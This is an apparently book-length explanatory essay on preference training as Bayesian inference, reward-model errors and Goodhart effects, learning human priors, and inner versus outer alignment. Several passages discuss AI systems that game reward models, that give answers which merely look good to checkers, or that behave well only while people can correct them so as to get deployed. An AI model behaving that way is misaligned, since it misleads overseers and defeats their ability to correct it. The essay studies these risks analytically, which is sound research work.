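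Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with reply A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and the reward model gives them rewards of 1, 2 and 5. A model that always gave reply C would get a reward of 5, but its divergence from the reference model would be ln(1/0.01), or 4.61. With β = 1, subtracting that divergence from the reward leaves a score of 0.39. The reference model scores 1.43, its average reward, because its divergence is zero. The best possible score is 1.79, from a model that mixes the three replies.

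### The optimum as a posterior

The best mixture is:

optimal probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the top line over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof resembles the one for the general Bayesian update. Rearranging the formula gives the reward as β × ln(optimal probability / reference probability) + β × ln Z. Substituting this into the training objective gives any model a score of β × ln Z minus β × its divergence from the optimal probabilities, so no other model scores as well as the one with those probabilities. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out this proof and notes that it also justifies a standard method of approximate Bayesian inference.

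| Reply | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 1, with an even reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 2 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| C | 5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(reward / β) as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. This is the general Bayesian update with the loss equal to the negative reward and w equal to 1/β.

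Their interpretation explains why the penalty is there. Without the penalty, the best model would give only the highest-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and argue that it would be a fault even if the reward function captured people's preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a model that can write only one thing. In translation, summarisation and dialogue, researchers who maximised reward alone found that the text became less fluent and less varied.

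Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to separate defining the probabilities designers want from then choosing an algorithm to approximate them. The definition needn't involve a numerical reward. If reply C contained a swear word, designers could rule it out by setting its probability to zero and rescaling the others to 0.61 and 0.39. A bad result could then come from badly chosen probabilities or from a poor approximation to them, and engineers could check for each fault separately.

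The target depends on all the parts together. The same reward of 5 gives reply C a probability of 25%, 90% or 94% in the table, so the reward model alone doesn't determine how the trained model will behave. The human model matters too. If the evaluators were only half as consistent as Bradley–Terry assumes, the same comparisons would imply reward gaps twice as large, for example rewards of 2, 4 and 10. With β = 1, the trained model would then give the three replies probabilities of 2%, 9% and 90%, the same as if the designers had halved β instead.

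### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to skip the reward model. It starts from the rearranged formula for the reward. The term β × ln Z is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it disappears when we compare two replies:

reward of A − reward of B = β × ln(A's trained probability / A's reference probability) − β × ln(B's trained probability / B's reference probability)

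Engineers put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the language model to make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty for moving away from the reference model is now implicit in these ratios.

In the example with β = 1, training makes reply C about 24.7 times as probable as before and reply B about 1.23 times as probable. The ratio of these factors is about 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3, the reward gap between C and B. But the trained model produces C only about half as often as B, so someone who had only that model and assumed the reference model gave all replies equal probability would infer that C's reward was 0.66 lower than B's. Recovering the reward requires the trained model, the reference model and β.

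Direct preference optimisation looks more like a single inference than the three-stage method does, since the comparisons change the language model in one step. However, the reference model is a weak prior. If an evaluator compares A and B once and chooses B, the loss keeps falling as the probability of A approaches zero, whatever the reference model and β are. A proper prior would stop one comparison from having so much effect. A reward model flexible enough to fit every comparison separately would have the same problem. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) cites a proof that direct preference optimisation can end in such a degenerate result.

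That one comparison also doesn't constrain how often the model gives reply C. A model that gave C 99% of the time would have the same loss as one that never gave it, provided the ratio between A and B was the same. The three-stage method would at least penalise the first model for giving C so often. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well its method generalises to unfamiliar replies, compared with an explicit reward function.

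Some methods don't use a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün show that one of them, Simple Preference Optimization, follows, with two practical adjustments, from an objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference model. Without those adjustments, the method amounts to using a uniform reference model, as in the last column of the table.

The method works well on a fixed set of comparisons, but Çağatan and Akgün had trouble with its objective when models generated new replies during training. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. At a learning rate that suited the usual penalty, all three soon began to exploit the reward model. Slower training helped the smallest model, but that model did just as well without the reward for randomness. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point. The experiments used single runs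 and an AI judge, but they are reasonable evidence that the reference model does more than keep the output varied.

### What is the reference model a prior over?

The prior in the tea example was about what a person wanted, but in Korbak and colleagues' reading it is about which text comes next. A reference probability of 0.01 means that the model seldom writes reply C, which could be because C is bad or because it is a correct answer to a hard question. The trained model's 48% for reply B is how often it will say B, not the probability that B is what people want. In McAlinn and Takanashi's terms, the result is a decision posterior and not a belief.

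The inference about values happens earlier, when engineers fit the reward model. The comparisons are the data, Bradley–Terry is the model of how people choose, and the network's inductive bias takes the place of an explicit prior. The reference model affects this stage too, because it usually generates the replies that evaluators compare, and the reward model starts from its weights. The parts therefore depend heavily on one another, but the whole process isn't one Bayesian inference about what people want.

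Fan's unified account covers both preference training and in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In in-context learning, the hypotheses are possible tasks, and the best predictor averages over them according to how well each explains the examples. This is ordinary Bayesian inference about an unknown task. For preference training, however, Fan replaces the likelihood with a score and calls it a pseudo-likelihood.

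In Fan's account, the two share a procedure in which engineers define a posterior and then train a network to approximate it. For preference training, they can sample replies from the reference model, weight each by exp(reward / β), and train on the weighted replies. In the example with β = 1, reply C should receive a quarter of the total weight. But there is a 37% chance that C never appears in 100 samples, which would leave it out of the training data. In Fan's experiments, methods that should give equivalent results made nearly identical updates when the reference model covered the good answers, and diverged when it didn't.

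Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, treat preference training as a different statistical problem. Their data are answers labelled good or bad, and they want the probability of each answer among the good ones. Simply fitting the good answers would waste the bad ones. A prior assumption that links the two groups makes both informative, and the reference model can supply it in more than one way:

- In one version, it describes all answers, good and bad together. If half the answers to a prompt are good, reply C can make up at most 2% of the good ones, because it makes up only 1% of all answers.
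- In another, it describes only the bad answers, which puts no such limit on C. Wang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation makes this assumption, and also assumes that good and bad answers are equally common.

Wang and colleagues report gains of 3–10% on two sets of mathematics problems from methods based on these two assumptions. Calling the reference model "the prior" therefore doesn't specify what that model is assumed to describe, and different assumptions about this can produce very different trained models.

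*Beyond RLHF* raises the more basic objection that a prior should matter less as data accumulate, whereas extra comparisons make the reward model more accurate without weakening the prior. Even if engineers knew the rewards of 1, 2 and 5 exactly, the language model would still give the three replies probabilities of 0.27, 0.48 and 0.25 with β = 1. They could lower β towards zero as the data grew, but then the language model would collapse onto reply C.

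The paper proposes assuming that evaluators' choices reveal an ideal language model:

chance of preferring A to B = (ideal probability of A)^γ / ((ideal probability of A)^γ + (ideal probability of B)^γ)

Under this assumption and some technical conditions, it proves that three training objectives approach the ideal model, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of comparisons. One of them closely resembles the usual objective with an added term for randomness. This approach is an improvement because the reference model's influence can now fade. But designers also have to choose γ. The comparisons in the example imply that the ideal model gives reply C 94% of the time if γ = 1 and 99.7% of the time if γ = 0.5. Both values of γ fit the comparisons equally well, so the ambiguity has moved from β to γ.

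### Uncertain rewards

A reward model normally gives each reply a single number, however little evidence it has. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which number to use if the reward is uncertain. Following the Bayesian reading, they treat exp(reward / β) as the probability that a reply is optimal, and average it over the possible rewards. For a normal distribution this gives:

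effective reward = mean + variance / (2β)

Uncertainty therefore raises the effective reward. The average of an exponential depends mostly on the highest values, so a small chance that a reply is excellent outweighs an equal chance that it is terrible. Hahami and colleagues also derive a pessimistic rule, in which an imaginary opponent can lower the rewards but is penalized for departing from the original distribution. This changes the plus sign to a minus, so uncertainty lowers the effective reward.

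Suppose the reward of reply C has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while the rewards of A and B are certain and β = 1.

| Rule | Effective reward of C | Probability of C after training |
|---|---|---|
| Use the mean | 5 | 25% |
| Bayesian reading | 7 | 71% |
| Pessimistic rule | 3 | 4% |

A designer maximising the expected value of the original training objective would use the mean, because the objective sums rewards weighted by their probabilities. The Bayesian reading gives a different answer because it treats an exponential score as a literal probability. This is a serious problem if the reading is used to guide design, because a language model is most likely to exploit unusual replies that the reward model can't judge well.

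The pessimistic rule also unifies several methods that average the scores of a group of reward models, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance. But how well it works depends on how good the estimate of uncertainty is. Standard reward models don't provide an estimate, and the models in a group can make the same mistakes. Hahami and colleagues derive the rule but don't test it in training.

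### From the formula to a training run

Designers tune β, and some adjust it during training to keep the divergence near a target. If β measured the strength of the evidence, they would set it by examining the evidence instead. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian view offers little help in choosing such settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that view but says that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model reaches a certain divergence. It cites a finding that the penalty increased the reward model's score at a given divergence without increasing the true reward.

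A training run may also fail to reach the optimum. Fan notes that widely used algorithms optimise approximations to the objective, and that the equivalence with Bayes' rule holds only for the ideal result. Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse two of the differences between actual training and this ideal in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*.

One is that the reward model learned from replies written by earlier models, while training applies it to replies from a model that keeps changing. Tang and colleagues prove that:

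average error in the reward after training ≤ √(1 + χ² divergence) × typical error on the reward model's own data

The χ² divergence also measures how far the new replies are from the old ones, and it rises steeply when rare replies become common. If the reward model learned from the reference model's replies, the multiplier in the three-reply example is 2.6 with β = 1 and 9.0 with β = 0.5. A typical error of 0.1 could therefore become 0.26 or 0.90. Designers can't choose a safe β without knowing how accurate the reward model is and where its data came from.

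The other difference is that engineers estimate the penalty from samples, and often cap each reply's contribution to keep training stable. Suppose they cap the logarithm of trained probability over reference probability at 2. With β = 1, a model that always gave reply C would score 5 − 2 = 3, while the mixture that was optimal without the cap would score 2.09. The cap changes which model is best, and more data wouldn't correct this. A higher cap distorts the objective less but makes the estimates noisier, and Tang and colleagues use their theory to suggest how to balance distortion against noise.

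### When the reward model is wrong

Engineers use the penalty mainly because they don't fully trust the reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the penalty protects against the reward model's errors. They write the learned reward as the true value of a reply plus an error, and find that the answer depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

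The table shows two ways to raise the average reward using a few replies with extreme scores. The reference model writes a reply scoring above t with probability 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case. Each way raises the average by about 20 in the heavy-tailed case and about 10 in the light-tailed one.

| Score of the extreme replies | How often the model must give them | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
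|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the model can raise its average reward without limit, for almost no penalty, by very occasionally giving replies with extremely high scores. If those scores are errors, the model is no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. With such a tail, the Bayesian formula doesn't give a posterior, because the normalising constant Z is infinite.

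Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and there is no limit to how good a reply can be. They then examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, although random text gave an ambiguous result for one model. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35.

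This is fairly reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Independence is also doubtful, because earlier experiments found that training too hard against a reward model made replies worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that replies with large errors tend to be bad in other ways. They also say that ordinary training may never find the catastrophic policies, even where these exist. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why preference training has worked.

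Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with Rényi divergences, which can penalise large increases in probability more severely. In the heavy-tailed example above, one Rényi divergence is 4.6 in both rows, so more extreme replies no longer receive a smaller penalty. They prove that such penalties limit the reward a model can gain for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, the stronger penalties reduced inflated scores and kept the learned reward closer to a better measure of quality.

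Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy gets. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic flow when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked a motorway's slip roads, so motorway traffic moved fast while cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

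If the correlation is r, and we measure gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ² divergence))

In the three-reply example, the theorem guarantees an improvement with β = 1 if the correlation is above 0.70. Lowering β to 0.5 optimizes the learned reward harder and raises its average from 2.47 to 4.67, but the guarantee then requires a better reward model, with a correlation above 0.80.

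Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this result in five simulated tasks. In the language task, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37. Training lowered the score to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with the usual penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. Using a penalty therefore mattered much more in this task than which of the two was used.

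The choice of penalty mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalising differences from the reference policy in individual actions gave no improvement over that policy, because small changes in dose added up to very different blood sugar levels. Penalising differences in how often the patient reached each state, and in the doses given there, closed most of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Language models that act as agents over many steps could have the same problem.

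In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) go further by training policies against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Across five environments, their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their method can also use prior knowledge about the true reward, for example that it is a weighted sum of known features, to rule out some of the worst possibilities. But the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be in states the reference policy never visits.

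Both methods need a value for the correlation, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Designers could estimate it by asking evaluators to score a sample of the reference model's replies. The estimate would apply only to that reference model, because a reward model that is accurate on one model's typical replies may be inaccurate on another's.

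## Can the prior itself be learned from people?

In preference training, the starting assumptions about people's values come mostly from the reward model's inductive bias, which nobody designed to match how people think. Some researchers have therefore proposed that machines learn these assumptions from people too.

### A network's bias and a person's beliefs

In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) considers how to use training questions with known answers, such as forecasts from the past few years, to answer new questions, such as forecasts for the coming years. The usual method is to fit a neural network to the training questions and apply it to the new ones. Its predictions then depend on details such as which solutions the optimiser finds most easily. Christiano says these predictions are nowhere near what a person would ideally believe after learning from the same data.

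Christiano considers this a safety problem as well as a waste of data. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an essay that explains and criticises the idea, describes how a network trained on questions people can check could learn either to give the most accurate answer or to give the answer that will look best to the checkers. For example, an adviser might be trained on questions about which phone someone would enjoy, then asked which career they would be glad of in thirty years. If the checkers are reliable, both policies give the same answers about phones but may give different answers about careers, so asking more questions about phones can't show which policy the network has learned.

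Christiano argues that networks may favour the second policy, guessing what will look good to the people checking, because it deals only with information people can check and so may be simpler. This is plausible but far from certain, since such guessing requires a model of the people checking, which isn't simple either. The essay also describes a worse possibility, in which a network acquires a goal of its own and answers well only while people can still correct it.

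### Searching for plausible assumptions

Christiano proposes searching for a body of assumptions, Z, that people find plausible and that predicts the known answers well. Z might be a few pages of text with some rules for extending trends, background facts and estimates of important quantities. The search maximises:

score of Z = log prior(Z) + sum over training questions of log P(answer | question, Z)

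People supply both terms by judging how plausible Z is and how likely each answer would be if Z were true. They only have to consider one training question at a time, which matters if there are billions of questions.

Beth Barnes worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI and explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, using photos of dogs. The people who label the photos know about dogs but can't identify every breed. All the huskies in the training photos are on snow, while some in the new photos are on grass. A network could fit the training photos by learning that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky, and would then get the new photos wrong.

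Suppose there are 100 training photos and three candidates for Z, with these invented figures:

| Z | People's prior | Probability they give each correct label | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves | 1 in 100 | 95% | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| A dog is a husky if the lower half of the photo is white | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | −13.8 | −2.0 | −15.8 |
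| Nobody can recognise a husky by looking | 1 in 10 | 50% | −2.3 | −69.3 | −71.6 |

The snow rule fits slightly better because snow is easier to recognise than a wolf-like dog, but people find the rule so implausible that the first description wins. Barnes sets out the full procedure:

1. People compare versions of Z for plausibility, and compare possible answers to questions on the assumption that a given Z is true. Two networks learn to imitate these judgements.
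2. A search uses the two networks to find the Z with the highest score. People also judge some of the versions that come up during the search, so that the networks stay accurate.
3. People use the best Z to answer a random sample of the new questions.
4. Another network learns to imitate those answers, and then answers the rest of the new questions.

People therefore decide how a lesson about dogs on snow applies to dogs on grass. Each network only has to handle the kind of question it was trained on.

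Up to a constant, the score is the logarithm of Z's posterior probability. *Notes on Learning the Prior* therefore interprets the best Z as the single set of assumptions a person would find most probable after updating on all the training questions. Christiano would prefer Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how many people each patient infects. The first term then becomes the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence of Z from people's prior. If the second term averages the log-probability of each answer over the hypotheses in Z, maximising the score is the rule of three with its ordinary loss and divergence, and the best Z is the full posterior.

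In value learning, people's prior could settle questions that behaviour can't. The ten cups of tea and coffee fit β = 1 and β = −1 equally well, so the search would favour whichever explanation people found more plausible. Few people would think that someone who keeps choosing tea dislikes it. Such judgements could supply the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

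But the prior counts only once, while the fit adds up over every photo. With more than about 300 photos, the snow rule scores higher than the description of the dog, and with 1,000 it scores −34.0 against −55.9. The search would then need to find a better Z, such as one that adds that this collection happens to show huskies on snow. If that Z fitted as well as the snow rule and people gave it a prior of 1 in 10,000, it would score −29.4, and people would know not to rely on snow elsewhere. A human prior therefore helps with large amounts of data only if the search can find sensible assumptions that predict about as well as the shortcuts do.

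### Difficulties with the search

An optimiser can't improve a text in small steps the way it improves a network's weights, so Barnes suggests asking people to propose versions of Z and training a model to imitate how they explore. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. A text containing everything a vision network has learned about images would be extremely long, and it isn't clear how instructions could help someone understand protein folding.

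Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". The search would adjust the weights and the notes together. A note that wrongly labelled a snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training photos equally well, but people might reject it after seeing that ears, tail and coat had no effect on the detector. This depends on people understanding the network well enough to judge the notes, and Barnes doesn't know what kind of notes would make that possible.

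The method also has to compete with ordinary training. Christiano says that searching for Z must be nearly as easy as fitting a network directly, although it seems harder. People using Z might also give worse answers than someone who had practised on the training questions for years. A larger Z, perhaps a whole library, could improve their answers if AI systems helped them use it. For example, two models could debate what the library implies about a question and quote short passages to a human judge.

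About a year later, Christiano had moved away from a Z much larger than the network and expected it would have to resemble the network's structure. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that the researcher Geoffrey Irving also thinks Z will probably end up as network weights. The essay suggests that the proposal might then become a form of interpretability research, in which people study a trained network to find out what it knows.

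A network still gives the final answers, so its inductive bias could return there. When a commenter raised this, Christiano replied that networks work well when the training examples are a random sample of the questions they will have to answer. But a random sample only ensures good answers on average. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that a network could give catastrophic answers too rarely for anyone to notice during training. Suppose it trains on 1,000 answers, then gives 10,000 more, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic. There is a 90% chance that no catastrophic answer appears in training, but a 63% chance of at least one afterwards.

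Christiano agrees that rare failures need a separate solution, and expects the method to remain vulnerable to images altered to fool a network. In the reply to Kokotajlo, Christiano adds that designers can't train a network to avoid rare bad answers until they can tell which answers are bad. This is a fair defence of the method as one part of a solution.

Christiano and Barnes describe a research proposal and report no experiments. Barnes has also said that the researchers had no version in mind that seemed likely to work. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) tests a related idea by representing concepts as hypotheses in ordinary language and fitting the prior over them to people's judgements. People don't have to write any hypotheses, because the method sums over the possible wordings. This is evidence that a machine can learn a prior from people,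 but it doesn't show whether people could use a learned Z to answer questions they couldn't answer alone.

### Learning without a perfect standard

Imitative generalisation relies on people's sense of what is plausible and on answers to the training questions, which would usually come from people too when the questions are about values. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski says that learning the human prior might get a machine 99% of the way, but that people don't fully endorse their own reactions. Children, for example, learn to speak well from people who make mistakes, grammar rules that have exceptions and teachers who are sometimes wrong. A machine that only imitated people would copy their spelling errors. Demski calls this kind of correct behaviour normativity, and wants machines to learn it even though no source defines it exactly.

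Demski's first requirement is that a machine shouldn't treat any feedback as certain. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to an action being harmful, and someone says the action probably is harmful. In a Jeffrey update, the person chooses the new probability, such as 90%, whereas with virtual evidence they choose only the strength of the evidence. If the remark multiplies the odds by 9, the probability of harm rises to about 8%. Later evidence can outweigh the remark under both methods, but virtual evidence doesn't require the person to know the right final probability.

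The machine should also be able to change how it interprets feedback. It might learn that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that they sometimes say "weird" when they mean "bad".

Every loss function must also be open to correction. Designers can't write down a perfect value function, so they might have the machine learn one. But the rule it uses to learn values could also be wrong. If the machine learns that rule too, it needs a rule for learning rules, and so on forever.

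Demski proposes combining all the levels in a single learner that accepts feedback about any of them and applies what it learns at one level to the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at almost every level. Demski explains in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that sharing lessons across levels is essential because people can give feedback on only a limited number of them. Without sharing, the learner would remain very uncertain about how to learn, so it could learn almost nothing about values.

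People should also be able to criticise how a machine reached its answer. Bayesian updating alone handles such criticism badly. Suppose a machine gives 40% probability to a harmless hypothesis and 30% to each of two hypotheses that involve manipulating people. If someone rules out one of the manipulative hypotheses, the other rises to 43%, when it should probably fall. Designers could add an overseer that learns which kinds of hypotheses are bad, but then nobody could correct the overseer, which might be equally bad.

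Demski's first design uses quantilizers. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that are probably safe, such as those people usually take. It ranks them by a value function and picks at random from the top few per cent. If 1 in 10,000 of the usual actions is catastrophic, choosing from the top 1% raises the risk to at most 1 in 100, however bad the value function is.

In Demski's recursive version, each quantilizer produces an action along with a value function, a safe distribution and a percentage for other quantilizers to use. The process repeats until another round would not change the distribution of results, so one stable distribution replaces the endless levels. The machine treats feedback at any level as evidence about which starting distribution to use.

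The design fails some of Demski's own requirements. Designers must decide how to turn each piece of feedback into an update, and the machine can't revise that decision later. The starting distribution may also be impossible to correct, because it could contain harmful programs that choose innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear, so that people giving feedback later would find nothing to remove.

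Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman raise further objections in a review of the agenda. Combining the levels requires the useful information in all of them to be finite. A learner that judges itself would depend heavily on its initial prior, and different learners might reach different conclusions about norms. The reviewers also doubt that language has a single standard of correct use, since journalists and novelists treat facts differently. They accept that a research agenda doesn't have to solve these problems. For value learning, the dependence on an initial prior seems the most serious objection, because designers would still have to choose that prior. The agenda, which is the first essay in Demski's series *Pointing at Normativity*, sets out requirements and analyses a design but doesn't test it in experiments.

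### Assuming that people want to be understood

In a discussion of Demski's agenda, Wentworth suggests starting with the assumption that someone is trying to communicate. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* explains this with a game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send one of three messages, and both players know the options.

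| Message | What Bob infers from its literal meaning | What he infers if Alice chose it to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, 50% each | Triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, a third each | Square |

Bob first uses the literal meaning of each message to work out how likely each object is. He then updates on Alice having chosen the message that gave her object the highest probability. If she had the circle, she would have said "round", so "red" must mean the triangle. She would have used one of the other messages for either red object, so "This is not a pipe" must mean the square. Another round of the same reasoning changes nothing, so Bob has reached a fixed point. Other fixed points exist, because Alice and Bob could agree on any code that respects the literal meanings, but Bob reaches this one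 because he starts from those meanings.

Despite its name, the communication prior is mainly a human model, because it describes how Alice's message depends on what she means. Like any human model, it can be wrong. If Alice picked a true message at random, "red" would mean the triangle only 60% of the time, but Bob would be certain that she meant the triangle. A commenter on Wentworth's post cites research finding that it can be more robust to assume that people act literally, probably because this doesn't rule out things they sometimes do. Lazarski and Fisac's robot had the same weakness when people didn't act as teachers.

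Wentworth recognises that people don't reason as perfectly as Alice, and would replace her with a rough model of how people choose their words. The machine could also treat its own source code as a message from its programmers and correct errors in it. Inverse reward design interprets a written reward function in a similar way, but Wentworth's proposal would leave every part of the system open to reinterpretation. The machine could work out the rest of what the programmers meant if the first version was close enough, but otherwise it would have no fixed assumptions to rely on.

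Wentworth says this solves almost none of the core problems of alignment. The proposal still needs a good enough model of people and a way to point to their values. Wentworth suggests using small models to study which errors a machine could recover from, but doesn't run any. Demski objects that the proposal hard-codes one theory of communication, which the machine might never get beyond. Wentworth largely agrees, and says there is essentially no theory to show that it could.

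### Using the model's own prior

Language models learn a great deal about people from text, so designers might be able to use a model's existing prior instead of teaching it a new one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), describe a method from Anthropic called internal coherence maximization. It fine-tunes a pretrained model on labels that the model itself has produced, with no labels from people. The method looks for labels that follow simple rules of consistency and have a high value of:

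mutual predictability = sum over examples of log P(label | example, all the other labelled examples)

The pretrained model supplies these probabilities. The consistency rules forbid, for example, labelling reply A better than reply B and also B better than A. Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm labels one example at a time and keeps or rejects each label depending on how it changes the overall score.

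Suppose a user prefers poems about the sun, and the model has to label the winner in each of four pairs of poems. If it picks the better-written poem each time, it might be able to predict each label from the other three with 90% probability, for a total log probability of −0.4. If it picks the sunnier poem each time but doesn't recognise the pattern, each probability might be 50%, for a total of −2.8. The first total is higher, so it chooses the better-written poems. Wen and colleagues give a preference for poems about the sun as an example of something their method can't discover, and say the method does no better than chance in that case.

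They tested the method with Llama 3 models on three tasks: checking solutions to mathematics problems, recognising common misconceptions and judging which reply is more helpful. It matched training on the labels supplied with the datasets and did better than training on labels from crowdworkers. They also trained a reward model, based on Claude 3 Haiku, without human labels and used it to train a chat assistant. The reward model beat its human-supervised counterpart on a standard benchmark. Another AI model trained to judge preferences also rated the assistant above one trained with human supervision.

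These results are good evidence that pretrained models already have usable concepts of truth and helpfulness. They are weaker evidence about Christiano's problem, because all three tasks had reference labels. "True" and "looks true to people" are both coherent ideas, so coherence alone may not be enough to distinguish them on questions nobody can check. The success with common misconceptions is encouraging, because popular belief and truth differ there.

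A consistency rule for comparisons can't distinguish a set of labels from the same set with every winner and loser swapped, because both are equally consistent. The choice between them then depends on the meaning of "better" that the model learned in pretraining. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives designers limited control over the trained model's behaviour, and that people still need to supply a task description or a written set of principles.

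The method also can't handle long inputs, because it puts many labelled examples into the model's prompt. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a more scalable version that trains the model on the labels instead. This version labels all the examples, resolves contradictions and divides the data into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the other groups and uses that copy to relabel the group. It then combines the new labels, trains the model on them and repeats the process.

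*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents a theory covering this method, debate and other ways for models to improve without outside labels. It defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's behaviours and treats the pretrained model as the prior, so maximising coherence is equivalent to finding the behaviours with the shortest description under that prior. The paper argues that a pretrained model gives the tightest worst-case guarantee of any available prior because it is the closest practical approximation to the process that generated the data. Whether this helps value learning depends on what the data are, since a prior that closely matches what people write could still be a poor guide to what they would want on reflection.

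Designers could also measure a model's priors before relying on them. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) does this with GPT-4 by feeding its guesses back to it. For example, if it guesses that a man will live to 80, the next question gives his current age as a random number between 1 and 80 and asks for a new guess. If the model draws each guess from its posterior, the guesses eventually follow its prior. Researchers had already used the same tasks to find people's priors, so GPT-4's could be compared with them. The tasks cover coin flips, causes and quantities such as baking times for cakes, but not human values.

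## Does a training objective have a meaning apart from its data and the model's biases?

A better prior, human model or reward function helps only if training produces a system that behaves accordingly. Alignment researchers often divide this task into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that rewards what we want. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained system pursues this objective rather than another goal that happened to score well in training.

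The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. It is mainly about mesa-optimisers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. People have since used the terms more widely and less consistently.

Under this split, one team could write down what people want as a reward function, while another works out how to train a network to pursue any reward function it receives. The first team would then have to judge whether its reward function was right without knowing which data and network the second team would use.

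A commenter on Wentworth's *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) gives the example of a system trained to find its way out of mazes in which every exit door is red. If the designers reward the system for reaching red objects, the objective is wrong, because some other mazes have blue exits. If they reward it for reaching the exit, the objective is right, but the system may still learn to head for red objects.

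If nothing else in the training mazes is red, the two reward functions give identical feedback, so training could produce the same network with either. Under the commenter's definitions, that network would count as an outer failure in one case and an inner failure in the other, because of a difference in the code that had no effect on training.

### One failure under four definitions

Wentworth treats evolution as an analogy for training. Reproductive success is the training objective, our ancestors' environment supplies the training data, and the modern world is deployment. A willingness to use birth control pills didn't affect our ancestors' reproductive success, because the pills didn't exist, but it lowers reproductive success today.

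Wentworth calls this an outer failure, and gives a general argument for doing so. Suppose a system behaves badly in deployment. If no system could have scored better in training, the objective and its data favoured a bad system, which is an outer failure. If a better-scoring system existed, training didn't fully optimise the objective. So if training fully optimises the objective, every remaining failure is an outer one, including deception. A system that behaves well in training only so that people will deploy it can get a perfect score, so the objective doesn't distinguish it from an honest one.

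In Wentworth's view, inner failures come from imperfect optimisation. Masturbation is an example, because it was possible in the ancestral environment and probably wasted a little effort that full optimisation would have saved. Another example is gene variants that make a parent more likely to pass them on, which can spread even if they reduce the number of offspring. The equivalent in machine learning would be a learned optimiser that exploits a flaw in the training algorithm.

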